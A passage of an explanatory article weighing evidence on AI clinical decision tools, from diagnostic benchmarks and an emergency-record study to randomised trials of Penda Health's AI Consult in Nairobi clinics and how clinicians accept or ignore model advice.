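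When using the list, the grader can count an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist writing to a colleague might leave to that colleague. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the percentages as scores on these cases, not as rates of harm in clinics. The percentages show what could happen if a doctor followed the model's answer and did nothing else.

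On this benchmark, the clinical tools did better than the best general models, as they had in Feng and colleagues' study. Instructions to be complete raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, perhaps because the tools already contain similar instructions. When the researchers changed details in each case that shouldn't affect the advice, every model did worse.

### Emergency patients on paper

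Using real patients' records makes a test more like hospital work, but a good diagnosis on paper doesn't necessarily lead to better care. Peter Brodeur and colleagues published such a test in *Science* in April 2026. The preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published title omits the word "superhuman". The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they did this at three stages of care, starting with triage.

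Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. According to epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of patients at triage, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. The model did at least as well as the doctors at all three stages, and the gap was widest at triage, when the record contained the least information. Blinding seems to have mostly worked, since in the preprint both graders answered "Can't tell" more than 80% of the time when asked for the source.

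The triage percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients. If we treat the answers as separate samples, a gap of nine patients between the model and the better doctor would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The comparison also involves only two doctors, too few to represent emergency physicians in general.

Outside experts mostly praised the study but objected to broader claims about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticises a press release for saying the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to write a second-opinion list of diagnoses from text, without managing a patient. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist, points out that emergency doctors also have to examine patients, listen to them and reassure their families.

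This objection seems right, and it applies to the doctors' scores as well as the model's. Someone had already questioned the patient and decided what to write down. A doctor who could see that the patient was grey and sweating might have done better than one who only read the notes. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the researchers didn't analyse which patients the model got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

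### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides some of the best evidence on the second gap, because researchers there collected both physicians' ratings and patients' outcomes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record in the background during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

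Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without the tool AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it, and about 48 treatment errors with it and 55 without. With GPT-4.1 as the reviewer, the reductions looked larger, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors.

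In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, which isn't a statistically significant difference. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, so an independent test was desirable.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred those from the AI group. The odds of experts agreeing that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

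The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the AI group, probably because the mix of AI and control patients differed between clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, and another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics were more likely to get worse, the raw comparison would partly reflect that. The adjustment is sensible, but the result deserves some caution because the adjustment changes its direction. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one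 more.

The trial therefore doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the care. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in diagnosis would prevent few failures. The researchers report that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

A less favourable explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The tool alerts clinicians when a record lacks important information, and the experts judged the record. A clinical officer who adds the missing temperature and a fuller history will look more competent, even if the patient leaves with the same prescription. The trial's measures of treatment fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Among feverish patients, 42% in the AI group and 46% of controls received proper antibiotic treatment. Among patients newly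 diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group and 24% of controls started treatment. Neither difference was significant, and both subgroups were small.

After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The measurement of this benefit didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes.

Patient outcomes may be too strict a test for some tools. Rodman told Spichak that nobody expects reference material to necessarily affect outcomes. That seems fair for a website where a doctor looks up a dose. It is less convincing for a system that interrupts consultations, because its purpose is to change what clinicians do.

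### Good advice ignored, bad advice accepted

Advice from a model that physicians rate highly can still have little effect, because the clinicians who receive it may not follow it. In the Penda trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Some officers may have known something about the patient that they hadn't written down, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the cases.

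Wu and colleagues found the same thing among US physicians. They asked 101 generalists to write management plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat, and two with any resources they chose. Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

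If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' original plans and the model's. Part of that gain comes from a scoring method that rewards complete plans, and a real patient may not want every suitable test. Still, the gain suggests that the physicians and the model each caught things the other missed.

The results differed in an experiment in the *Science* paper, where physicians using GPT-4 scored 41% on questions about managing patients, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for physicians without AI. Xing suspects that the physicians deferred to the model. They may have, but they could also have reached a similar score by rejecting some of its good advice and correcting some of its errors.

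These trials provide more evidence about clinicians rejecting good advice than about them accepting bad advice. Some of the evidence about accepting bad advice comes from the evaluation panels. In the South African study of hospital diagnoses, a second set of physicians rated about two of 12 harmful diagnoses much safer than the original panel had. The physicians in the Ben-Gurion study were about equally satisfied with OpenEvidence and GPT-o1, although most of GPT-o1's references didn't exist. Busy doctors would probably miss more than these physicians, who had agreed to evaluate answers carefully.

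The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the model makes them and how often clinicians miss them. At Penda, the experts judged 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In the earlier study, between 35% and 45% of visits produced a red alert. If both rates held across the network's 1,000 or so daily visits, with one red alert per visit that produced any, clinicians would receive about 15 to 19 doubtful alerts a day. They would miss three or four of these if they recognised 80% of them, and nine to eleven if they recognised 40%.

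A panel that rates the model's output can estimate only the first of these rates. To estimate the second, a hospital could put known errors into drafts, have clinicians check the drafts during a simulated shift, and count how many of the errors they correct.
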